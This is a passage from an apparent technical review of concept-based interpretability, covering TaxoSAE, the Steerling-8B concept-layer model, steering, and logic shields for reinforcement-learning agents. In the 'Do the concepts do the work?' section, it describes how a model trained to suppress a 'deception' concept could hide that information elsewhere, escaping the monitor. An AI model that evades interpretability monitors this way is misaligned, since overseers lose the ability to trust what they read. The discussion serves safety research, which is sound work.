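With Gemma-2-9B, this method beat raw activations on all 12 tasks. The largest gain was in matching mathematical statements in the proof languages Lean 4 and Metamath, where the score rose from 0.21 to 0.66. (A score of 1 means that the right match always ranks first.) Without the weighting, the features did worse than raw activations in 15 of 18 comparisons, because features that respond to almost everything outweighed the informative ones. A random dictionary with the same weighting also did worse than raw activations, so the learned features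 contribute to the gains too.

These results support using many features together to judge similarity. This is easier than deciding whether one proposition is true, because a similarity judgment can still be correct when a few features are misleading, while a rule that depends on a single feature fails whenever that feature is wrong.

### Training features to follow a rule

Researchers can train features to fit a set of concepts instead of hoping that suitable ones emerge. *TaxoSAE* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with "is a" rules, such as "a cow is a mammal" and "a mammal is a vertebrate". An ordinary autoencoder might have an active feature for "cow" but none for "mammal", and nothing would mark this as inconsistent.

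TaxoSAE stacks three autoencoders, one for each level of the hierarchy. The first has a reserved feature for each specific concept, such as "cow", and learns it from labelled questions. The second reads the first one's reconstruction of the activations and has a reserved feature for each broader class. Its training target is the class whose members have the highest total probability at the level below. If the first level gives 0.5 to "cow", 0.2 to "bat" and 0.3 to "eagle", then "mammal" gets 0.7 and "bird" gets 0.3, so the second level trains on "mammal". The third level works the same way. People therefore only have to label the specific concepts, and TaxoSAE uses the rules to derive the labels for the broader classes.

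In ordinary autoencoders, questions about one class activated hundreds of features. Guo and colleagues measured this as the effective number of features, which accounts for how evenly the activation is spread. For the middle level of a hierarchy of animals, the number was 416 in an ordinary autoencoder and 1.7 in TaxoSAE. For biographical facts, it fell from 298 to 1.5. Having so few features per class makes it much easier to tie a concept to a symbol.

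It also makes the concepts easier to edit. With one concept suppressed, the model correctly answered at most 2% of the questions about it but still 91% to 100% of the others. Suppressing the best matching feature of an ordinary autoencoder reduced accuracy on other concepts more. At the middle level, that accuracy fell to 43% for animals and 60% for biographical facts.

Replacing one concept with another worked less well. If an edit changes "cow" to "eagle", the model should answer "feathers" when asked what covers a cow's body. For specific biographical relations, replacements using TaxoSAE succeeded 84.7% of the time, compared with 81.8% using ordinary features. For the broader groups of relations, the rates were 41.8% and 12.2%. TaxoSAE had almost no advantage for classes of animals, where the rates were 27.6% and 25.5%.

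The hierarchy helped with concepts absent from training. On questions about 24 new animals, TaxoSAE found the right class 63.9% of the time, compared with 26.0% for ordinary features. When a question directly named one of the two broadest animal categories, its accuracy was only 50.6%, about the same as guessing.

The experiments were small. The main ones used GPT-2 small, which the researchers had first trained on the facts in the test, and each hierarchy had only 18 specific concepts. Repeating the biographical test with the slightly larger Qwen2.5-0.5B gave similar results. The "is a" rule is also only a training target, so the levels of a hierarchy can still disagree on new inputs.

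A program can also learn links between features from data instead of following a person's rules. Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, fitted a network of dependencies to 64 features of GPT-2 Medium. In the fitted linear model, changing the features with the most outgoing links had 5.7 times as much effect on other features as changing random ones. They did not change any features in GPT-2 itself, so it remains untested whether the language model's features depend on one another in the same way.

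## Language models built around a concept layer

ActivationReasoning and GAVEL look for concepts in language models that have already been trained. A language model can also learn named concepts during training, as a concept bottleneck model does with images. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early form, in which each neuron in one layer learns to represent a particular concept. The design can classify or generate text. It scaled to classification datasets of more than 500,000 texts without using GPT-4 to label the concepts.

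Its concept lists were short and specific to one dataset. For news articles, the concepts were categories such as world, sport, business and technology. Four topics are enough to sort articles, but not nearly enough to predict the next word. A general-purpose model needs a much longer list and a way to represent information that the list omits.

The company Guide Labs built such a model, Steerling-8B, and released it in February 2026. It has about eight billion weights. In August, *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) called it the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable.

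### How a word gets its score

Steerling-8B is a diffusion model. Training hides some of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to fill them in, working on blocks of 64 tokens. For each hidden token, its 32 layers produce a list h of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary model sends h straight to the output layer, which gives every possible token a score. The higher the score, the more probable the token. As Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) explains, Steerling-8B first splits h into three parts:

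h = k̂ + û + ε

- k̂ comes from 33,732 known concepts, which have names. A small network gives each one a value between 0 and 1. Each concept also has a learned vector, and k̂ is the sum of these vectors multiplied by their values.
- û comes in the same way from 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model finds during training and which have no names in advance.
- ε is the residual, which holds whatever the concepts miss.

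The output layer only multiplies and adds, so the score of a token y splits the same way:

score(y) = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

where W_y stands for the output layer's weights for y. Suppose the concept "red light" has a value of 0.8 and its vector multiplied by the weights for "stop" gives 2.5. The concept then adds 2.0 to the score of "stop". Halving its value takes away 1.0, as long as everything else stays the same.

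These contributions are exact because the residual is defined as the remainder, so the three parts always add up to the original h. This would be true even if the concepts were meaningless. The split is useful only if the named concepts contribute a good deal and their names describe them accurately.

An earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no residual and passed only k̂ + û to the output layer. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in a smaller model. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the sensible ending for a text, accuracy was about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Guessing gives 25%. The company therefore kept the residual, but randomly deletes parts of it during training so that the model relies on it less.

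### Where the concepts come from

Guide Labs found no existing list of concepts that was broad enough, so it built one in three stages:

1. Mistral Small, a language model with 24 billion weights, read 44 million short passages and wrote 10 to 15 tags for each. This gave about 14 million different tags.
2. A program grouped similar tags into 80,000 clusters. Mistral rated how well each cluster held together, and about 17,000 failed. It named the others, and merging near-duplicates left more than 33,000 concepts.
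3. A smaller model learned from these results and labelled the whole training text, about 11 billion passages.

Most of the concepts are topics, and 38% belong to science. Separate lists added about 80 tones, 38 kinds of reference to demographic groups and eight categories relevant to alignment.

A label says that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage but not at which word. Training therefore combines the concept's values k₁ to k_n for the n tokens of the passage into one probability,

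P = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)…(1 − k_n)

and compares P with the label. If a concept has values of 0.5 and 0.2 at two tokens and 0 elsewhere, P is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

Guide Labs had nine people check a small sample of 100 concepts by showing them the words most typical of each. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses, and that the words were incoherent or noisy in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people then rated possible names without knowing their source. Mistral's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other participants had written.

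That is reasonable evidence for the names, but it doesn't test whether the labels on individual passages are right. Mistral rated the smaller model's labels at an average of 2.94 on a five-point scale, where 2 means "weakly present" and 3 means "moderately present". Mistral had also written the original tags, so it was not an independent judge.

### The 84 per cent

Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release post, reports that over 84% of the contribution to each token comes from the concept layer. The later technical report gives 87.6%. Its formula for the share is

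(|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y|) / (|k̂·W_y| + |û·W_y| + |ε·W_y|)

The 84% share counts discovered concepts as well as known ones, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction a person can read. If the known concepts contribute 1 to a score, the discovered ones 6 and the residual 1, the share is 88%, although the known concepts account for only one eighth of the total. The formula also ignores signs. If the known concepts add 5, the discovered ones subtract 5 and the residual adds 1, the share is 91%, yet the final score equals the residual's contribution.

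The release post also reports that removing the residual from the finished model had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This suggests that the model does not depend heavily on the residual for those tasks. The test left the discovered concepts in place, so measuring how much the named concepts can do alone would require removing the discovered ones too.

### What the layer costs

Guide Labs trained next-token and diffusion models of several sizes, each with and without the concept layer, and compared the lowest error each kind reached with a given amount of computation. The models with the layer did slightly worse. The company describes the difference as a fixed offset that does not grow with scale, though the gap narrows in the fitted curves. Because the list of concepts has the same length in every model, the concept layer makes up about 89% of the weights in the smallest model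 but 4% in Steerling-8B. Guide Labs thinks this partly explains why the gap narrows.

The budgets the company lists for these experiments run from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ operations, a factor of about 50, although it writes that they cover three orders of magnitude. Steerling-8B used 7.6 × 10²² operations, roughly 250 times the largest budget, and has no equivalent model without a concept layer to compare it with. The estimate of how much capability it loses to the concept layer is therefore an extrapolation. The fitted curve predicted an error of 2.61 for Steerling-8B, and the actual error was 2.72.

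Guide Labs also compared the model with others of similar size on seven benchmarks:

| Model | Computation relative to Steerling-8B | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4 | 67.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B's lead over Llama 2 comes from mathematics, mainly a test of school word problems on which it scored 44.4 and Llama 2 scored 13.1. On the five benchmarks without mathematics, Llama 2 averaged 64.0 and Steerling-8B 61.8. LLaDA, also a diffusion model, scored ten points higher than Steerling-8B overall with about twice the computation. The models also differ in training data and method, so the table cannot isolate the effect of the concept layer, but it shows that a model with such a layer can reach the level of ordinary small models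 from 2023. Nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of the leading models of 2026.

### Steering by name

Steering Steerling-8B works much as it does in ActivationReasoning, except that the added vectors are learned as part of the model's own computation instead of coming from a separate autoencoder. A program adds them in several layers before the concept layer.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested steering on 100 concepts, with 20 prompts each. Mistral rated how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read, each on a scale from 0 to 2. Steering raised the concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371.

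An alternative is to ask for the concept in the prompt, and the technical report includes that comparison for 72 concepts. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
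| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main training, steering made the text noticeably worse, and many rarer concepts never became active at any strength. Guide Labs attributes both problems to the model not having been trained with such changes. It therefore included steering in a further round of training. This helped, but steering still only matched the combined score that prompting had reached before this round. A built-in vector for each concept was evidently not enough to make steering reliable.

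Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) reports that suppressing concepts, or copying the concept values of the reply "I cannot help with that", reduced harmful answers to a set of harmful prompts from 80% to 29%. This shows considerable control over the output, but copying a refusal would also make the model refuse harmless requests, so the method needs a separate way to determine when to apply it. The reported rates cover only harmful prompts.

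### Do the concepts do the work?

A post on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match concept labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. The post calls this "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the readings of the tools used to inspect it. The model may then learn to produce good readings while its behaviour has other causes.

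The design answers the narrowest version of this objection, because a known concept with a value above zero changes token scores by an amount anyone can calculate. Guide Labs requires this of any model it calls inherently interpretable. But the concept layer comes after all 32 ordinary layers, which may already have determined the answer. The "red light" value could rise because those layers have determined that the answer is "stop", in which case the explanation would reverse cause and effect. The company says it does not claim the whole model is understandable.

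A concept can also affect the output but mean something other than its name. Guide Labs acknowledges this form of leakage and gives the example of a "sports" concept that also encodes gender. One of its experiments shows that good predictions do not prevent the problem. Early in training, the company replaces the predicted concept values with the labels, then gradually does so less often. Phasing out this replacement completely in a small model did not change the model's capability, but the match between the concepts' names and the words they promote scored only about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when half the replacements continued. The finished Steerling-8B scores 3.77, again with Mistral as the judge.

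The comparison with the forbidden technique is only partly fair. Steerling-8B's labels describe the text, so training rewards the model for registering concepts that are present and does not reward hiding them. If someone instead trained the model to keep a concept such as "deception" low, it could lower that value and carry the same information in its discovered concepts or its residual. Guide Labs suggests that future training could reward models for which concepts they use to make decisions, and the objection would apply fully to such training.

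An independent test gave discouraging results. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, asked Steerling-8B to recognise patients who needed urgent care. Among 132 dangerous cases written by a doctor, it caught 47 and missed 85. For each case, they chose the 20 concepts most associated with success on that kind of danger and set them to various values. The best results came from setting them to 0, which is odd for concepts that should help. Doing the same to random concepts worked about as well:

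| Concepts set to 0 | Missed cases corrected | Caught cases lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 associated with the danger | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

The best steering method for Qwen 2.5 7B, which has no concept layer, used a direction computed from the model's own successes and failures. It corrected 19 of the 79 cases the model had missed and lost only 4 of the 65 it had gotten right.

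This result is weak evidence against concept layers in general, because Steerling-8B could barely do the task. Across all 400 cases, it flagged 35% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones, and changing concepts cannot bring out knowledge that a model lacks. The model also generated its answers with some randomness, so even an irrelevant change could alter an answer by chance. Still, the result counts against the idea that a user can fix a wrong answer just by finding concepts associated with right answers and changing their values.

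### Concepts without rules

Steerling-8B has concepts but no logical rules. Its output layer adds up contributions from the concepts and a residual, and any of them can outweigh the others. If "pedestrian" adds 2 to the score of "stop", the discovered concepts or the residual can still subtract 5. Nobody can therefore conclude from the weights that the model will answer "stop" whenever the "pedestrian" concept is active.

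The model therefore tests whether a network can represent concepts people use, on a far larger scale than the bird and X-ray models. This is the first step of the argument for linking concepts to rules. The model also tests part of the last step, whether changing a concept changes the output predictably. It does not test whether rules over the concepts can express how the model reaches a decision.

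Adding rules would first require using thresholds to turn the concept values into propositions, as ActivationReasoning does, and checking those propositions against human labels. The list of concepts would also need to change. A list of mostly topics can help identify a text about threats, but a rule against "making a threat" has to distinguish a threat to the user from a news report about a threat.

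The rule would then need a way to control the output. A monitor like GAVEL could read the concept values and stop the model. Guaranteeing that the output follows the rule is harder, because the discovered concepts and the residual could override a rule that only added to the scores. The rule would have to act after the scores are computed, by giving forbidden outputs a probability of zero. This is easy for a single forbidden word, but whether a reply contains a threat depends on the whole reply, so the system would have to check complete replies.

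## Rules over concepts in agents that act

A rule is easier to enforce on an agent that picks from a short list of actions, such as "accelerate" and "brake", than on a language model that writes whole replies, because a program can check each action before the agent takes it. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions in an environment and receives a numerical reward for their results. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the probability of each action in each situation, to increase the total reward.

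The usual policy is a neural network that maps pixels directly to actions. A concept-based policy first lists the objects in view, then computes relations between them, such as distance or "left of", and uses those relations to choose an action.

### From objects to an action

BlendRL (2024) combines a rule-based policy with an ordinary neural network. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) describes how BlendRL plays Kangaroo, an Atari game in which a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey. The numbers here are invented, and the third step is simplified.

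1. A program lists the objects on the screen with their types and positions.
2. For each relation, a function turns the positions into a truth value. If the kangaroo stands to the left of a ladder, "left of ladder" might get 0.9, and "right of ladder" and "on ladder" 0.05 each.
3. Weighted rules turn these values into support for actions. One rule is "go right if the player is left of a ladder". If similar rules cover going left and climbing, and all have equal weights, going right gets a probability of 0.9.
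4. The system mixes this policy with the network's:

π = β · π_network + (1 − β) · π_rules

A second set of rules determines β, the weight given to the network. These rules favour the network when a monkey or a thrown coconut is close, and the rule-based policy when nothing is around. If a monkey approaches, β might be 0.7. If the network gives going right a probability of 0.1 and the rule-based policy gives it 0.9, the final probability is 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34.

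The rules therefore explain the kangaroo's route better than its fights, where the network makes most of the decisions. Setting β to 0 gives a policy much like that of NUDGE, an earlier system that chose actions by rules alone. Such a policy is easier to understand, but purely symbolic policies often handle fine-grained movements badly.

### The wrong paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built agents that choose actions based on relations between objects. They first trained a small network on the relations, then converted it into a decision tree that a person can read. In a skiing game, for example, the tree steered right because the horizontal distance to a flag was more than 15 pixels.

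In Pong, the agent and a computer-controlled opponent each move a paddle up and down to return a ball. The tree showed that the agent based its moves on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the opponent's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the vertical positions of that paddle and the ball had a correlation of 0.996.

To test this interpretation, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. Both the concept-based agents and ordinary networks fell to the level of random play. Heat maps had not revealed the fault in the ordinary networks because the highlighted areas, the ball and both paddles, looked sensible.

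The correction removed the opponent from the list of objects, so the agent could not use it. The table gives scores in ordinary Pong, where the range is −21 to 21 and random play scores −20.7.

| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-based, before the correction | 17.2 | Level of random play |
| Concept-based, after the correction | 17.5 | Able to play |
| Ordinary network | 16.4 | Level of random play |

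The ordinary score barely changed, so neither the fault nor the repair could be detected from it. This case is stronger evidence for readable concepts than Wagner's test with wolves in snow, because nobody had planted the fault. But the researchers had to know enough about Pong to see that the agent didn't need the opponent's position. Their choices did not help in every game. In Boxing, the agents scored 97.1 with all the concepts and 69.0 without those the researchers considered unimportant.

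People can also use concepts to define extra rewards. In the skiing game, Delfosse and colleagues first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, and the agent learned to stop between them. They then rewarded both progress towards the flags and speed, and the score rose from −23,004 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human player. Naming the concepts made the reward easy to write and revise, but the first version still rewarded the wrong behaviour.

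### Shields

A probabilistic logic shield lowers the probability of actions that the rules judge unsafe. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, define the shielded policy π⁺ as

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) · P(safe | s, a) / Σ_b π(b | s) · P(safe | s, b)

Here π(a | s) is the original probability of action a in situation s, and the sum is over all available actions b. P(safe | s, a) is computed from the rules and the detected facts, using the same kind of probabilistic logic as in DeepProbLog.

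In the paper's example, a car's detector gives a probability of 0.8 that there is an obstacle ahead, and a rule gives a probability of 0.9 that accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash. Accelerating is therefore safe with a probability of 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the only alternative is braking, which is always safe, and the policy gives each action a probability of 0.5. The chance of a safe step is then 0.5 × 0.28 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.64. The shield lowers the probability of accelerating to (0.5 × 0.28) / 0.64 = 0.22 and raises that of braking to 0.78, which increases the chance of a safe step to 0.84.

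The probabilistic shield forbids an action completely only if the action has no chance of being safe under the rules. Older shields reject every action they consider unsafe, but they need yes-or-no facts. They would round an obstacle probability of 0.8 up to "obstacle" and block acceleration, which is safer in this case. However, they would round 0.4 down to "no obstacle" and leave the probability of accelerating at 0.5, even though accelerating carries a 36% risk of a crash. The probabilistic shield would lower that probability to 0.39.

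Yang and colleagues trained agents to collect stars among fixed fires and among moving fires, and to drive round a track without touching the grass. During training, they also penalised policies that remained unsafe after shielding. The table compares their agents with two alternatives.

| Sensors | Compared with | Rule violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | No shield | −50.2% | +0.5% |
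| Perfect | Rejecting shield | −25.7% | +4.8% |
| Noisy | No shield | −51.3% | +4.5% |
| Noisy | Rejecting shield | −24.5% | +6.5% |

Improving safety did not reduce reward on average, but about half the violations remained even with perfect sensors. In the driving game, the sensors showed where the grass was but did not capture the car's inertia, so an action could look safe when it was already too late to turn. The rejecting shield led to 18% more violations in that game than using no shield.

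Looking further ahead reduces violations, but the computing time rises quickly. In the game with moving fires, checking three steps ahead instead of one reduced a normalised measure of violations from 0.82 to 0.57 but increased the time per evaluation from 0.01 to 0.66 seconds. Checking four steps took 27 seconds per evaluation.

Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this cost by learning how safe a whole manoeuvre is, such as driving to the next junction on the right. If each of three steps is safe with a probability of 0.9, the manoeuvre is safe with a probability of 0.9³ = 0.73. After each step, training moves the estimate for the current position towards

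(safety of this step) × (estimated safety of the rest)

The estimates come from experience, so nobody has to describe how traffic will develop. The shield then applies the same formula as before, with manoeuvres in place of single actions.

The new shield was tested in LogiCity, a simulated city in which the agent must reach a goal without hitting pedestrians. On one map, the agent had a 30% chance at each step of having to repeat its last move. The new shield reduced violations there by 75% compared with the step-by-step shield, or by 98% if it had learned the safety estimates beforehand. The 75% is the fairer figure, because learning beforehand takes extra experience on the same map, and the 98% probably leaves out any violations during that learning. On a larger map, agents with the step-by-step shield broke few rules but never learned to reach the goal, while agents with the new shield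 learned to reach it.

### Learning what "near" means

BlendRL needs a person to write the function for each relation, and the right function depends on the game. In Kangaroo, being "left of a ladder" matters only if the ladder starts on the same platform. In the skiing game, the player has to react to a flag before reaching it.

GRAIL learns these functions from play. For each relation, a small network turns the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects into a truth value. Training on reward alone could swap "left" and "right", so a language model first writes a rough definition of each relation as program code. Training then minimises

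(loss from playing) + w × (difference from the rough definition)

where the weight w can shrink to zero during training, so that experience has the last word.

Shindo and colleagues first trained the rule-based policy in simplified games without enemies. The table gives the average total reward. Where there are two figures, the first is for definitions from GPT-4o and the second is for definitions from Claude.

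| Source of the relations | Kangaroo | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary network) | 1,045 | 453 |
| Written by experts | 3,683 | 983 |
| Written by a language model | 1,112 / 910 | 783 / 559 |
| Learned from reward alone | 1,280 | 953 |
| GRAIL | 3,540 / 3,625 | 874 / 981 |

GRAIL nearly matched the experts in both games. The rough definitions were essential in Kangaroo, but in Seaquest learning from reward alone worked about as well.

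In the full games, a high reward did not always mean the agent had achieved the game's main goal. In Kangaroo, GRAIL earned the highest reward, 8,155, but reached the joey only 0.79 times per game, compared with 3.48 times for BlendRL with expert relations. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to rescue divers, BlendRL earned the highest reward, 4,706, without completing a rescue, while GRAIL with GPT-4o completed 1.05 rescues per game.

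Some of the learned meanings suit their games well. In Seaquest, "close to an enemy" covers a wide horizontal band because enemies enter from both sides and move sideways. Others were wrong in some runs of Kangaroo, where "left of ladder" also responded to ladders on other platforms and "on ladder" favoured the top platform, probably because reaching it earns so much reward. Shindo and colleagues found that such errors typically arose when w was too small.

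Performance also improved as the relations moved away from the language model's definitions. The relations may have adapted to the game, but they may also have lost their meaning. If "left of ladder" appears only in the rule for going right, training can turn it into "going right is a good move here". The rule would then work well but explain nothing, so someone still has to check whether each learned relation matches its name.

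### Predicting what an action will do

A world model predicts how an environment will change, which lets an agent plan before it acts. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues (2026) built one that learns concepts from images, while people supply the rules for how the environment changes. They also cite work by Xi and colleagues (2026) on the opposite problem, learning when an action is possible and what it changes.

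Their main test was a grid with two rooms. The agent has to press a button to open a door, avoid lava and reach a goal in the other room. For every cell, a network estimates whether it contains the agent, a wall, lava and so on. One rule of change is

(agent in cell 2 ∧ action "right" ∧ no wall in cell 3) → agent in cell 3 at the next step

Each training label covers a whole run and records only whether the agent reached the goal, whether it stepped on lava and whether the door opened. From 200 runs, the network still learned all the concepts with an F1 score of 1.00, and from 50 runs it reached 0.98. The rules connect the concepts at every step of a run, which leaves far fewer wrong solutions than a single "stop" label does.

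Even so, training could settle on a false solution. One rule states that if the agent tries to move right but stays where it is, there is a wall to its right. A network can satisfy this rule by never detecting an agent. Andreoni and colleagues therefore let the rule change the "wall" concept but not the "agent" concept. Without such restrictions, the F1 score was only 0.25, even with 3,200 runs. The choice of logic also mattered, since product logic worked while Gödel logic reached only 0.18.

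The system plans by searching for a sequence of moves that reaches the goal according to the rules. The table compares the percentage of tasks it solves with the percentage solved by LeWM, a neural world model without rules. The table also covers a second game, Ice Slider, in which the agent slides until it hits a rock or the edge.

| Task | Concepts and rules | LeWM |
|---|---|---|
| Two rooms with a button, no lava | 100 | 37.8 |
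| Two rooms with lava and a door that keeps opening and closing | 94.9 | 7.2 |
| Ice Slider, up to 20 moves | 100 | 69.1 |
| Ice Slider, fewest possible moves | 100 | 3.6 |

For the moving door, the researchers rewrote the rules of change without changing the trained network. This is a good example of the control that editable rules are meant to give. It also makes the comparison with LeWM uneven, because LeWM received no description of the new door, although it did see a new image after every five moves. The method requires complete rules for a world without chance events, in which a single image shows everything relevant. Nobody can write complete rules for a busy street, and Andreoni and colleagues warn that weaker rules may bring back reasoning shortcuts.

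### When the detector is wrong

The Atari agents in these studies got object positions from OCAtari, a program that reads them from the game's memory, so they did not have to find objects in the pixels. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a worse detector by hiding objects 5% of the time and shifting their positions by a few pixels. In versions of their agents that kept a neural network for the last step, this noticeably reduced performance in only one of nine games. But random errors like these are easier to cope with than consistent ones, such as always missing the same kind of object. A list of objects can also omit information the agent needs, such as the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

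Shields depend on perception in the same way. The noisy sensors in Yang and colleagues' tests were more than 99% accurate, and Ascari and colleagues assumed correct rules and perfect sensors. If there is an obstacle in front of the car but the detector gives it a probability of only 0.05, accelerating is rated 95.5% safe under the rules. The shield then lowers the probability of accelerating only from 0.50 to 0.49, and the car has a 0.44 probability of crashing.
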